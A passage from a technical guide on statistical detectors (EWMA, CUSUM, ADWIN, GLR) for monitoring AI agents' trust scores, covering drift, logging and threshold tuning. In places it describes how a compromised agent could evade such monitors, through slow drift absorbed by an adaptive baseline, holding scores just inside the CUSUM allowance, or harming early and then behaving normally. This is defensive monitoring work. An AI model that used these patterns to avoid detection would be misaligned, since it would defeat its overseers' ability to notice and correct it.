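Freezing the baseline removes the third blind spot, but behaviour also changes for good reasons. Kloft and Laskov reject unlimited memory as impractical because a detector that never discards old data can't adjust to new conditions, and normal network traffic changes with the time of day. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in network traffic as "permanent, partly adversarial". An AI agent may get harder tasks, new tools or a new underlying model, and any of these can shift its scores without making it less trustworthy.

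Suppose harder tasks lower the healthy mean in the running example from 0.90 to 0.80. A monitor with a frozen baseline and a band of 0.15 then flags about one action in six, indefinitely. With a baseline that uses λ = 0.02, the monitor raises about three false alarms over the next 100 actions and then stops raising them. If operators keep the frozen baseline and widen the band to stop the alarms, the monitor will also miss larger real declines.

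Legitimate drift can hide an adversary's slow changes. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) warns of this in greenhouse monitors that retrain on recent data to keep up with plant growth and the seasons, but it gives no measurements.

Regular cycles are easier to deal with. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) looked for leaks in a water network by comparing pressure readings from two consecutive periods. The method reacted to weekends when each period was a day long, but mainly found the leak when they used whole weeks, because the weekly cycle cancelled out. However, they also prove that many common ways of choosing the two periods leave some harmful changes undetectable. Combining detectors helps, because a change then stays hidden only if all of them miss it. Their proofs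 assume unlimited data, so they don't cover drift that is merely too slow to stand out from noise.

### Adaptive windows

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which keeps a window of recent observations and compares the older part with the newer part. If their means differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older part. Otherwise, the window keeps growing. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on ADWIN's false positive and false negative rates.

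The growing window makes ADWIN better at finding slow drift than an EWMA baseline with a fixed λ. A simplified version splits its window in half and raises an alarm when the means of the halves differ by four standard deviations. Under a drift of d per action, the means differ by dW/2 in a window of W scores, while the standard deviation of that difference shrinks as W grows, so any steady drift eventually raises an alarm, however slow it is. In the running example, if the window starts with the drift, a drift of 0.003 causes an alarm after about 41 actions and a loss of 0.12. A drift of 0.0003 takes about 190 actions, but by then the loss is only 0.06. ADWIN's actual test is stricter about chance differences and would usually take longer.

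After the alarm, however, ADWIN discards the older scores and treats the lower level as normal. If the software adapts automatically, a long decline is recorded as a series of small changes that each appear resolved. The operator should therefore record the mean at each alarm and compare it with the starting level.

*The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can miss changes when the model it monitors adapts to them. The study used a forest of decision trees that kept learning from new data, and a separate monitor that accumulated the forest's errors, as a CUSUM does. On simulated financial data with 1,080 changes, the monitor detected none, because the forest learned the new pattern before enough errors had built up. When the forest did not replace trees in response to drift, the same monitor detected 913. ADWIN detected 1,063 on the adaptive forest,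 since it compares averages and doesn't need errors to accumulate.

The result depends on the data. In the simulation, the forest made no errors before the change. On a noisier benchmark of insect recordings, the adaptive forest caused 86 alarms for a single real change, and ADWIN also did badly. Making the forest less adaptive lowered its accuracy by about 24 percentage points after a severe shift in another simulation. For a trust monitor, the risk would be a judge that learns from an agent's recent output, because the judge's raw scores could recover without any improvement in the agent's behaviour.

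"Concept drift" is the machine-learning term for a change over time in the data or in what they mean. Most drift detectors assume that such changes happen independently of the system they monitor. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that an adversary's changes depend on the deployed model, because the adversary is trying to evade it. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) therefore proposes a drift detector designed to give poisoned data less influence, and a measure of how much performance a detector loses as poisoning increases.

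An adversary may also want to trigger the drift detector. *Online AutoML* (2026) warns that poisoned data can cause false drift alarms and make a learning system reset its model too early. A trust monitor that automatically rebuilds its baseline after each alarm would have the same weakness, since an adversary could trigger an alarm and then supply the data for the new baseline. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that accompany them. Showing that a judge resists manipulation therefore does not show that its drift detector does too.

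### Comparing with a fixed reference sample

*An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022) presents TRUST-LAPSE, a method designed to detect when a trained model is receiving inputs it can't handle by comparing them with a fixed reference. It gives each input a mistrust score based on how much the model's internal representation of that input differs from those of a random sample of the training data. A statistical test then compares the scores in a sliding window of recent inputs with those in a reference window from the training sample. The windows hold 25 inputs for images and 50 for speech and brain recordings.

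Because the reference doesn't follow the inputs, a slow change should add up until the test can detect it. In the running example, the difference between the means of two groups of 50 raw scores has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a limit of 0.03 would raise few false alarms. A drift of 0.003 per action would reach this limit after about 32 actions, and a drift of 0.0001 after about 325, with a loss of little more than 0.03. A CUSUM against a fixed baseline works on the same principle.

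Bhaskhar and colleagues tested detection in each field on 1,000 artificial streams of 10,000 inputs. More than 93% of the brain-recording streams and 97% of the speech streams had error rates below 20%. But the streams switched abruptly between familiar and unfamiliar data, and detection within one window length counted as correct. The tests therefore support the method for sudden changes, but its advantage on slow drift is supported only by the reasoning above.

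The TRUST-LAPSE experiments also show that false alarms depend on what the score measures. In one experiment, a model trained on spoken digits from one collection could also recognise digits from another. Several rival methods tended to flag the second collection as unfamiliar because its recordings had different statistical properties. TRUST-LAPSE mostly accepted these recordings and was better at flagging new words. A fixed reference will stay valid for longer if the score responds to the quality of the behaviour and not to every change in its circumstances.

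Sometimes the judge drifts rather than the agent. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already scored. The judge rescores the anchors at intervals. A change in the agent can't affect the anchors, so any shift in their scores must come from the judge. Without this check, a provider's silent update to the judge could look like a decline in every agent it scores.

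A fixed reference also preserves whatever was wrong with the original record. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that research on poisoning during operation doesn't fully cover contaminated data collected during development. Someone should inspect the reference sample before the operator freezes it.

### Slowing and reviewing baseline updates

Between a frozen baseline and a freely moving one, a designer has several options.

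A monitor can detect slower drift by comparing a fast and a slow moving average of the trust scores. *HoloAegis* (2026), a safety filter for language models, does this with a conversation's content and raises an alert when the two averages move too far apart. If trust scores drift steadily by d per action, the difference between the averages approaches d(1/λ₂ − 1/λ₁), where λ₁ is the faster weight and λ₂ the slower. With weights of 0.1 and 0.02, that is 40d. Averaging removes enough noise to set the alert limit at a difference of about 0.025, so drift slower than 0.0006 per action goes undetected. A trust score then takes about 470 actions to fall by 0.30 unnoticed, instead of 100.

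A **delayed baseline** leaves out the most recent m scores, which increases the gap from d/λ to d/λ + dm. With λ = 0.02, L = 0.15 and a delay of 500 actions, the fastest drift that escapes detection drops from 0.003 to less than 0.0003 per action. The delay also gives the operator time to discover a compromise before its data enter the baseline. *Temporal robustness against data poisoning* applies a related idea to training data. It describes an attack by how early it started and how long it lasted, and gives guarantees for attacks limited in time even if the number of poisoned samples is unlimited. However, with a delayed baseline, every legitimate change causes false alarms for at least as long as the delay, which is 500 actions in this example.

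With baseline updates capped at 0.0005 per action, a drift of 0.003 per action triggers an alarm on the 60th action, compared with the 51st for a frozen baseline. Drift slower than the cap still goes undetected.

A median is a more robust average than a mean because a minority of bad scores moves it less. If a fifth of the agent's actions score 0.30, the mean falls to 0.78 but the median only to about 0.88. Using the median therefore protects a baseline shared by many agents, or one in which harmful actions are rare. It doesn't help against a steady drift in all of an agent's scores, because the median of the last 50 scores lags exactly as far behind as their mean.

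These measures slow an unnoticed decline but do not limit its total size. Human review can limit it. Suppose the baseline may not fall below 0.85 without approval, and the monitor raises an alarm when the mean of the last 50 raw scores is more than 0.03 below the baseline. A steady decline then triggers an alarm by the time the mean falls below 0.82, however slow the decline is. The reviewer should compare the proposed baseline with the original one, because a series of small approvals could otherwise add up to a large decline.

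## Deciding which version of the score to test

A detector can read the raw score, the smoothed score or the published score, and the choice limits what it can find. Most of the tests in the previous section read raw scores. In many systems, though, other software can access only the published score, or the log stores only that score.

Suppose the system in the running example averages the raw scores with λ = 0.1 and then lets the published score change by at most 0.01 per action. The table shows the raw, averaged and published scores after an agent at 0.90 takes one bad action, both for a moderate fall in the raw score and for a total collapse.

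| Stage | Moderate fall | Total collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.72 | 0 |
| After smoothing | 0.882 | 0.81 |
| After the rate limit (published) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Both raw scores are beyond the three-standard-deviation limit of 0.75. The smoothed scores still differ, but the moderate fall is only 1.6 standard deviations of the smoothed score, too little for an immediate alarm. The published scores are identical.

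### Undoing an EWMA

An EWMA makes the raw score harder to see without destroying it. Rearranging the update formula gives

raw score = (new − (1 − λ) × old) / λ

If the log shows 0.900 followed by 0.840 and λ is 0.1, the raw score for the second update was (0.840 − 0.9 × 0.900)/0.1 = 0.30. Smoothing therefore loses no information when the detector has λ and every update at full precision.

Rounding makes the recovered score less accurate, because dividing by λ magnifies small errors. In the worst case, the recovered score is off by (2 − λ)/λ times the rounding error, which is 19 times for λ = 0.1 and 99 times for λ = 0.02. If the log keeps two decimal places, each entry can be off by 0.005, so the recovered score can be off by 0.095 with the faster EWMA and 0.495 with the slower one. The slower EWMA's error is too large to distinguish a healthy 0.90 from 0.45. With three decimal places,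 the errors shrink to about 0.01 and 0.05, but the slower EWMA's error is still as large as the standard deviation of the healthy raw scores.

Gaps in the log also lose information. If the log keeps only every tenth value of the faster EWMA, the same algebra recovers only a weighted average of the ten raw scores between logged values. One action scored 0.30 among nine ordinary ones lowers that average by 0.04 to 0.09, depending on its position, whereas its raw score is 0.60 below the others.

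A reader can also recover raw scores from the other averages under similar conditions. For a 50-action mean, each new raw score equals the one from 50 actions earlier plus 50 times the change in the mean. The reader therefore needs the first 50 raw scores, and rounding errors build up from one window to the next. For a Beta mean, the reader can recover each observation if the log also records the number of observations so far. If the published score is a weighted total of several averages, as in Microsoft's toolkit, the reader can't tell from the total alone which component fell.

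### Why an active rate limit cannot be undone

A cap is different because it gives the same output for many inputs. When the published score drops by exactly 0.01, the reader learns only that the score feeding the cap was at least 0.01 lower. Noise aside, the published score is the same for 13 actions whether the agent in the table keeps scoring 0.72 or 0. After that, it begins to level off above the permission cutoff of 0.70 if the agent is scoring 0.72, and keeps falling if the agent is scoring 0. During those 13 actions, an operator who has only the published score can't tell whether the agent has become a little careless or is sabotaging everything it works on.

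The loss also comes when the raw scores are most needed. While the agent is healthy, the faster EWMA moves by more than 0.01 in only about one update in twenty, so the published score usually equals the average and the raw scores can be recovered. After a serious compromise, the raw score is more than 0.10 below the average, and the cap takes effect.

A cap applied directly to the raw scores is active most of the time, in about 85% of healthy updates, because a raw score is usually more than 0.01 away from the published one. The log then records little more than whether each raw score was above or below the published score. That is still enough to reveal a change. A healthy agent at 0.90 has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of six full downward steps in a row, so such a run is good evidence that something has happened. But the alarm comes on the sixth action instead of the first, and it doesn't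 show how bad the change is. (A jump test would be no use here, since the cap keeps every step below its limit.)

### Correlation and false alarms

A detector that reads the smoothed score directly needs different limits, even where the smoothing is reversible. Successive averages are correlated even when the raw scores are independent, because they share most of their raw scores. Two neighbouring values of a 50-action mean, for example, have 49 in common. Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, points out that an EWMA turns independent observations into a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value equals a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise. That fraction, 1 − λ, is also the correlation between neighbouring values, which is 0.9 for the faster EWMA and 0.98 for the slower one.

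The same description explains the standard deviation of σ√(λ/(2 − λ)) given earlier. If the raw scores have variance σ² and the average has settled to a variance V, one update gives

V = λ²σ² + (1 − λ)²V, so V = σ²λ/(2 − λ)

In the running example with λ = 0.1, V is 0.00013, the square of the familiar 0.0115.

A designer who doesn't know the formula might estimate the spread from the published scores. One common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the differences between neighbouring scores by √2, which is correct for independent observations. These scores are correlated, so neighbours differ little, and the shortcut gives √λ times the true figure, or 0.0036 instead of 0.0115. About a third of a healthy agent's scores would then fall outside limits set at three times this estimate, instead of the expected 0.3%.

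With the right standard deviation, the error is in the opposite direction. Lucas and Saccucci calculated how wide the limits must be for a false alarm every 500 observations on average. The third column below shows the average run length you would expect from the same limits if you wrongly treated the averages as independent.

| λ | Limits, in standard deviations of the average | Run length expected under independence | Actual run length |
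|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 3.090 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 2.998 | 368 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 2.814 | 204 | 500 |
| 0.03 | 2.437 | 68 | 500 |

Someone who assumes independence would therefore set the limits too wide, which would cause fewer false alarms than planned but make real changes take longer to detect. Wieringa found both effects in autoregressive data with a correlation of 0.6.

Detectors that add up evidence have the opposite problem, because they count a run of correlated bad scores as repeated, separate evidence. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated the effect for a stream of good and bad observations, 1% of them bad. A CUSUM designed for independent data averaged 29,249 observations before a false alarm. This fell to 18,465 with a correlation of just 0.05 between neighbouring observations, and to 2,271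 with a correlation of 0.5, or about thirteen times as many false alarms. The correlation in a smoothed trust score is far higher than that.

#### Correcting for correlation

*Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) describes the two usual remedies for correlated data. The designer can keep the data and adjust the limits, or predict each value from earlier ones and test the prediction errors, which should be independent if the model is right.

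For an EWMA, the second remedy leads back to the raw score, because the statistically correct test of a smoothed score begins by removing the smoothing. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) considers an autoregressive series in which the mean changes and the correlation does not. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit a change than no change, then depends only on the new value minus the correlation coefficient times the old one. In a smoothed trust score, that quantity is new − (1 − λ) × old, which is λ times the raw score.

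When the raw trust score jumps, the smoothed score moves gradually, and every prediction error after the jump contains the full change in the raw score. Both the change and the noise are scaled by λ. This avoids the problem that gave tests on prediction errors a poor reputation for positively correlated data. Wieringa studied series whose level jumps all at once. In those series, the first prediction error after the jump contains the whole shift, but the forecast then adapts, and later errors contain only a fraction 1 − φ of it, where φ is the correlation.

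Wieringa's warning does matter if the raw scores are themselves correlated, for example because the agent works through batches of similar tasks. For a single-observation test on such data, Wieringa found that adjusting the limits reduces performance only a little at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6 but a good deal at 0.9. Larsen and colleagues propose testing a moving window of prediction errors for a shift at any point within it. In their simulations, this test detected changes about as well as a CUSUM on the same errors and was better at identifying when they occurred. The operator of a trust monitor could use that date to decide which actions to review.

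### Smoothing inside the detector

A detector can still use averaging. Wieringa explains that averaging reduces noise by a factor of about 4.4 for λ = 0.1, which more than makes up for the correlation it introduces, provided the limits suit the smoothed data.

Lucas and Saccucci give an example with 19 simulated observations whose mean rises by about one standard deviation after the tenth. An EWMA with λ = 0.25 raises an alarm at the sixteenth observation, while a test on single observations with the same false alarm rate raises none, although several later values are visibly high. Their chart plots the raw observations alongside the average, so a reader can see both the trend and the individual values.

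Running a second detector on a score that someone has already smoothed for another purpose can delay detection. Knoth and colleagues tested this by feeding an EWMA into a CUSUM and comparing the combination with a CUSUM on the original data, tuned for a fair comparison. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the combination was slightly faster only if the change came within about the first five observations. For a shift of one and a half standard deviations, the plain CUSUM was faster whenever the change came. They conclude that for any such combination, some plain CUSUM performs at least about as well with less effort.

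#### Low-count data

Smoothing helps most when a single observation contains little information. Renz, Cutajar and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Count Time Series Anomaly Detection*, studied streams of rare events, such as sales of expensive items, where several zeros in a row may be normal or mean the service has failed. They generated 60 artificial series with daily-style cycles, whose peaks ranged from almost no events to about 400 per time step, and inserted periods when the expected count dropped by 10% to 100%. Several standard detectors did little better than chance on the sparsest series.

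They then applied an EWMA with a decay rate of 0.125 to the anomaly scores. This raised the area under the precision-recall curve in most settings and never lowered it. Precision is the share of flagged points that are real anomalies, and recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector flags. The area summarises both across all thresholds. The improvement was particularly large on low-count data with a forecasting method that responds only to drops.

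A further experiment measured how much smoothing delays detection. Renz and colleagues used that forecasting method on a low-count series with drops of 50% to compare the EWMA with sliding windows that reported the mean, median, maximum or minimum of recent anomaly scores. For each threshold they recorded the time to detection and the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. The EWMA gave a better trade-off between the two measures than all four windows at every threshold. Detection was fastest without smoothing, but it then made many errors, and the F1 score never exceeded about 0.3.

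The anomalies in these series lasted 20 time steps on average, which gives a smoothed score time to respond, but an attack that consists of one harmful action would not. On real Walmart sales data with inserted anomalies, Renz and colleagues also saw the smoothed anomaly score stay high after an anomaly had ended in the high-count series, where there was little noise to remove. A trust monitor resembles the low-count series when its raw scores are pass or fail and failures are rare. One failure then means little, so the detector needs some form of memory. However, Renz and colleagues smoothed the score inside the detector and applied the threshold to the result, so their findings don't support running a detector on a trust score that the permission system has already damped.

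#### LEAD-Drift and the choice of threshold

*LEAD-Drift* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) also smooths a score inside the detector. It monitors a computer network for gradual departures from what the operator intended. A small neural network uses measurements such as processor load and service response to estimate the risk of a failure within a set period. The system smooths this estimate with a five-sample EWMA (a weight of 1/3 on the newest value) and raises an alert when the smoothed value crosses a threshold.

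The data were synthetic, with one sample a minute and about one gradual failure per simulated day, plus harmless periods of heavy load. The system detected every failure, on average 53.6 minutes in advance, with 0.81 false alarms a day. A method that measured the network's distance from a healthy state gave 7.3 minutes less warning than the system. A weighted sum of the measurements gave 3.4 minutes more warning than the system, but with about four extra false alarms a day. Smoothing adds little delay here, because a five-sample EWMA lags a steady rise by two minutes. Hossain and Aljoby don't report results without smoothing, so we don't know how much it contributed.

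Their stated aim is to get as much warning as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed limit. But they choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, arguing that the information needed to set such a limit may be unavailable. F1 sets no limit on false alarms and doesn't measure warning time. When calculated minute by minute, it gives the same penalty for missing the first ten minutes of a warning period as for missing the last ten, although only missing the first ten delays the alert.

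F1 also depends on how common failures are. With one failure and 0.81 false alarms a day, about 55% of alerts are genuine. On a network that failed once a month, the same system would raise about 24 false alarms for every genuine alert, so only 4% of alerts would be genuine. Compromised agents are presumably rarer still. Anyone tuning a trust monitor should therefore decide how many false alarms per week the operators can investigate, set the threshold so that healthy data stays within that limit, and then measure the detection delay. Hossain and Aljoby caution that their generator leaves out missing measurements, overlapping incidents and unfamiliar kinds of failure.

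### What to read and what to log

Permissions may depend on the published score, since damping protects a well-behaved agent from a single misread action. Detectors should use the raw score and apply any averaging they need, with alarm limits calculated for that averaging. For every update, the log should record both scores at full precision, along with λ, the cap and the average before the cap is applied.

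With such a log, an auditor can recompute the published score from the raw scores and check for differences, which would reveal a stage applied twice or a setting changed without notice. If a supplier provides only the published score, the auditor should find out whether it passes through a cap. If it doesn't, the auditor can reconstruct the raw scores from an exact record of every EWMA update; otherwise, the supplier has to provide them.

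## Choosing and tuning the change detectors

A detector that uses raw scores still needs a rule for deciding when they have got worse. The four standard rules differ mainly in how much of the past they use. Each compares new scores with a fixed baseline, given by the healthy mean μ and standard deviation σ. An action t with score xₜ has a shortfall dₜ = μ − xₜ, which is positive when the score is below the mean. The versions described here respond only to falls, since a trust monitor rarely needs an alarm for good behaviour.

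### The four tests

**Shewhart test.** An alarm sounds when a single shortfall is too large:

dₜ > Lσ, usually with L = 3

Walter Shewhart developed the test for factory production and described it in a 1931 book. It has one parameter and no memory, so it suits large, sudden changes.

**EWMA chart.** Roberts proposed this chart in 1959. It raises an alarm when the EWMA of the raw scores falls more than L of its own standard deviations below the healthy mean. A small λ suits small changes, and setting λ to 1 gives the Shewhart test.

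**CUSUM.** Page introduced the cumulative sum in 1954. It adds up the shortfalls after subtracting an allowance k from each, and never lets the total go below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and h sets how much evidence an alarm requires.

In the running example, take k = 0.025 and h = 0.25, and ignore noise. If the raw scores drift down by 0.003 per action, the shortfall first exceeds the allowance k on action 9, when it is 0.027. The total then grows by 0.002, 0.005, 0.008 and so on. It reaches 0.222 after action 20 and 0.260 after action 21, which exceeds h and raises the alarm. By then the scores have fallen by 0.063. A sudden fall of 0.60 adds 0.575 and raises the alarm on the first action.

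**Generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test.** CUSUM needs a k that suits the expected change. The GLR test instead tries every possible starting point for the change and estimates its size from the data. For normal scores this means adding up the last m shortfalls, for every m, and dividing each sum by its own standard deviation:

Gₜ = max over m of (dₜ + dₜ₋₁ + … + dₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / (σ√m), with an alarm when Gₜ > c

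The sum with m = 1 is a Shewhart test, and sums with larger m test for smaller changes that have lasted longer. However, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that memory and computing time grow at least in proportion to the length of the record. Designers often limit m to a window, but the best window depends on the unknown size of the change.

The table shows the results of all four tests on the running example, again without noise. At these settings, each test would raise a false alarm roughly once every 700 to 1,700 healthy actions.

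| Test | Setting | Alarm for a drift of 0.003 | Alarm for a fall of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | score below 0.75 | action 51 | action 1 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.1 | average below 0.866 | action 20 | action 1 |
| CUSUM | k = 0.025, h = 0.25 | action 21 | action 1 |
| GLR | c = 3.675 | action 23 | action 1 |

Noise matters most for the Shewhart test, because one unusually bad score during the decline can trigger it. With normal noise, it would catch this drift after about 27 actions on average, still later than the other tests.

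### What the optimality proof covers

CUSUM has a stronger theoretical justification than the other tests. For independent observations, the best evidence for a change is the likelihood ratio Λₜ, which is how probable the new score is after the change divided by how probable it is before. If the scores are normal and the change lowers their mean by Δ, then

log Λₜ = (Δ/σ²)(dₜ − Δ/2)

When k is half of Δ, CUSUM adds up this quantity without the constant factor. With Δ = 0.05 the factor is 20, so an h of 0.25 corresponds to a log likelihood ratio of 5. The alarm therefore sounds when the recent scores are about 150 times as probable with the change as without it.

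In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by its largest average delay over every possible time of change and every possible healthy history before it. The best detector has the smallest such delay among all those with at least a given average run length to a false alarm. Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches this optimum as false alarms become rare, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal at every false-alarm rate. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) recounts both results. The worst history for CUSUM is one that leaves its total at zero, so the tabulated run lengths for a CUSUM starting at zero are also its worst-case delays.

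The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is closely related to CUSUM. CUSUM can be written as Vₜ = max(1, Vₜ₋₁)Λₜ, and Shiryaev–Roberts replaces the maximum with a sum, Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁)Λₜ. It has the shortest average delay when the change comes in the distant future, after many false alarms and restarts, which fairly describes monitoring an agent that works normally for months. But Moustakides and colleagues found that for a change in the mean of a normal distribution, the two procedures differ noticeably only when the change is small.

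#### When an adversary chooses the change

The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the designer knows their distribution before and after the change. An adversary chooses the post-change distribution, so the designer can only guess Δ.

Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, derived what a wrong guess costs when false alarms are rare. Let A be the average run length to a false alarm, δ the shift that CUSUM expects and μ* the actual shift, both in standard deviations. Their limits imply these approximate delays:

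- CUSUM: ln A / (δμ* − δ²/2), if μ* is more than δ/2
- GLR: 2 ln A / μ*²

The two delays are equal when μ* = δ, and the GLR delay is shorter for every other shift. CUSUM takes a third longer than GLR when the shift is twice the expected size. A shift of less than half the expected size is smaller than k, so the CUSUM total tends to shrink and only noise can push it over the limit. In the running example, a compromised agent that averages 0.88 would still set off an alarm after about 60 actions. If the adversary can also remove the noise and hold every score at 0.88, the total never leaves zero.

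Detection time depends on how a change develops as well as on its initial size. Han and Tsung simulated a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation, with a false alarm every 870 observations. It needed 7.8 observations on average to detect a change that started at one standard deviation and grew to 1.25, but 128 when the change started at one and faded to 0.25. An attacker who does some harm quickly and then behaves almost normally can therefore stay undetected for much longer than one whose behavior keeps getting worse.

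The GLR test seems the better default when the designer has no good reason to expect a particular size of change and has enough computing power to run it. Han and Tsung proved that it detects changes of every size faster than CUSUM, except at CUSUM's design shift, but the proof applies only in the limit of very rare false alarms. At a rate of one false alarm every 870 observations, CUSUM was still faster for some changes near its design shift and for some very small ones. Knoth nevertheless argues that routine monitoring should use GLR more.

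### Run lengths for sudden shifts

The next table gives the average number of observations until an alarm for shifts that begin with the first observation. The figures come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, except those for the Shewhart test with wider limits, which follow directly from the normal distribution. All the tests are two-sided. On average, the first two have a false alarm every 370 observations and the other three every 465.

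| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart, ±3σ | EWMA, λ = 0.4 | Shewhart, ±3.07σ | CUSUM, k = 0.5σ, h = 5σ | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 370 | 465 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 58 | 189 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 12.7 | 51.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.35 | 7.02 | 4.01 | 3.71 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.12 | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.21 | 2.01 | 1.85 |

CUSUM and an EWMA with λ = 0.2 are almost interchangeable. Both detect small shifts faster than the matching Shewhart test but are slightly slower at three standard deviations. An EWMA with λ = 0.4 is at least as fast as the matching Shewhart test for shifts up to three standard deviations, but slower than CUSUM on small shifts.

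The table assumes that the change comes at the start of monitoring. Later on, inertia can make the EWMA slower.

A monitor that alarms only on falls has half as many false alarms. The CUSUM in the table, which uses the running example's settings, then averages 931 healthy observations between false alarms.

### Run lengths for slow drift

Run lengths for step changes are a poor guide to drift, because a drifting mean passes through every size of shift on its way down. Statisticians therefore calculate separate tables for drift, in which the mean moves by a fixed amount with every observation. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* and *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* list figures that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009. Zou, Liu and Wang compared one-sided tests with a false alarm about every 1,730 observations. The Shewhart column comes from the normal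 distribution, with a limit of 3.25σ to give the same false alarm rate.

| Drift per observation, in σ | Shewhart | CUSUM, k = 0.25σ | CUSUM, k = 0.5σ | CUSUM, k = 0.75σ | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | EWMA, λ = 0.11 | EWMA, λ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 484 | 231 | 275 | 317 | 215 | 253 | 297 |
| 0.005 | 184 | 86.6 | 98.6 | 112 | 83.6 | 92.6 | 106 |
| 0.01 | 115 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
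| 0.05 | 35.5 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 21.1 | 22.0 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

For drifts of up to 0.01σ per observation, the tests with the longest memory perform best. These are the EWMA with λ = 0.035 and the CUSUM with k = 0.25σ. Around 0.05σ, the CUSUMs and EWMAs perform nearly equally well, and for faster drifts a shorter memory is better. The Shewhart test becomes the best option only when the drift reaches somewhere between 1σ and 2σ per observation, which is too fast to count as slow drift. In the running example, 0.05σ is 0.0025 per action, close to the drift of 0.003 used so far.

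Memory length matters more than the choice between CUSUM and EWMA. For a drift of 0.001σ, lowering the CUSUM's k from 0.75σ to 0.25σ saves 86 observations, and then switching to the matching EWMA saves another 16.

Older results show the same pattern. Gan's 1991 figures, which Knoth also lists, compare three EWMAs that each give a false alarm every 500 observations. For a drift of 0.001σ, the average run length is 185 with λ = 0.047, 231 with λ = 0.242 and 289 with λ = 0.676. For a drift of 1σ, the order reverses, and the average run lengths are 5.3, 4.3 and 4.1. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991), by Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, shows roughly where the best λ changes. With a false alarm every 465 observations, λ = 0.133 was best up to a drift of about 0.1σ, λ = 0.25 from there to about 0.4σ, and λ = 0.5 beyond that.

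The slowest drifts take longest to detect but have done the least damage per action by the time they are detected. With k = 0.25σ, a drift of 0.001σ has lowered the mean by 0.23σ when the alarm comes, compared with 1.5σ for a drift of 0.1σ. This pattern depends on keeping the baseline fixed.

### Tuning in order

CUSUM is the easiest of the four tests to tune, because each of its two parameters answers a separate question.

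The **smallest change that matters** should be chosen by the harm it would do, not by how easy it is to detect. In the running example, the mean falls by 0.05 if one action in twelve scores 0.30 instead of 0.90. The example assumes that the operator would want to know about a drop of this size but would tolerate a smaller one.

**Setting k to half of that change** gives 0.025 here, or half a standard deviation. A smaller k would find slower drifts sooner, as the drift table shows, but would need a larger h to keep false alarms down.

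**Set h from the tolerable interval between false alarms.** A standard approximation by David Siegmund gives the average run length of a one-sided CUSUM on normal scores. With k and h in standard deviations and b = h + 1.166, it is

(e²ᵏᵇ − 2kb − 1) / (2k²)

The same formula gives the delay for a shift of δ if k is replaced by k − δ. For k = 0.5:

| h, in σ | h in the running example | Healthy actions per false alarm | Delay for a fall of 0.05 |
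|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 940 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 2,600 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 19,000 | 16 |

Raising h by one standard deviation nearly triples the time between false alarms but delays detection by only two more actions, so a strict limit on false alarms adds relatively little delay.

Suppose an operator runs 50 agents that each act once a minute, for a total of 72,000 actions a day. With h = 0.25, the detector would raise about 77 false alarms a day. If the team can investigate only four a day, it needs at least 18,000 actions per false alarm, so h should be 0.40. The detector then flags the drift of 0.003 on action 25 instead of 21, and still flags the sudden fall on the first action.

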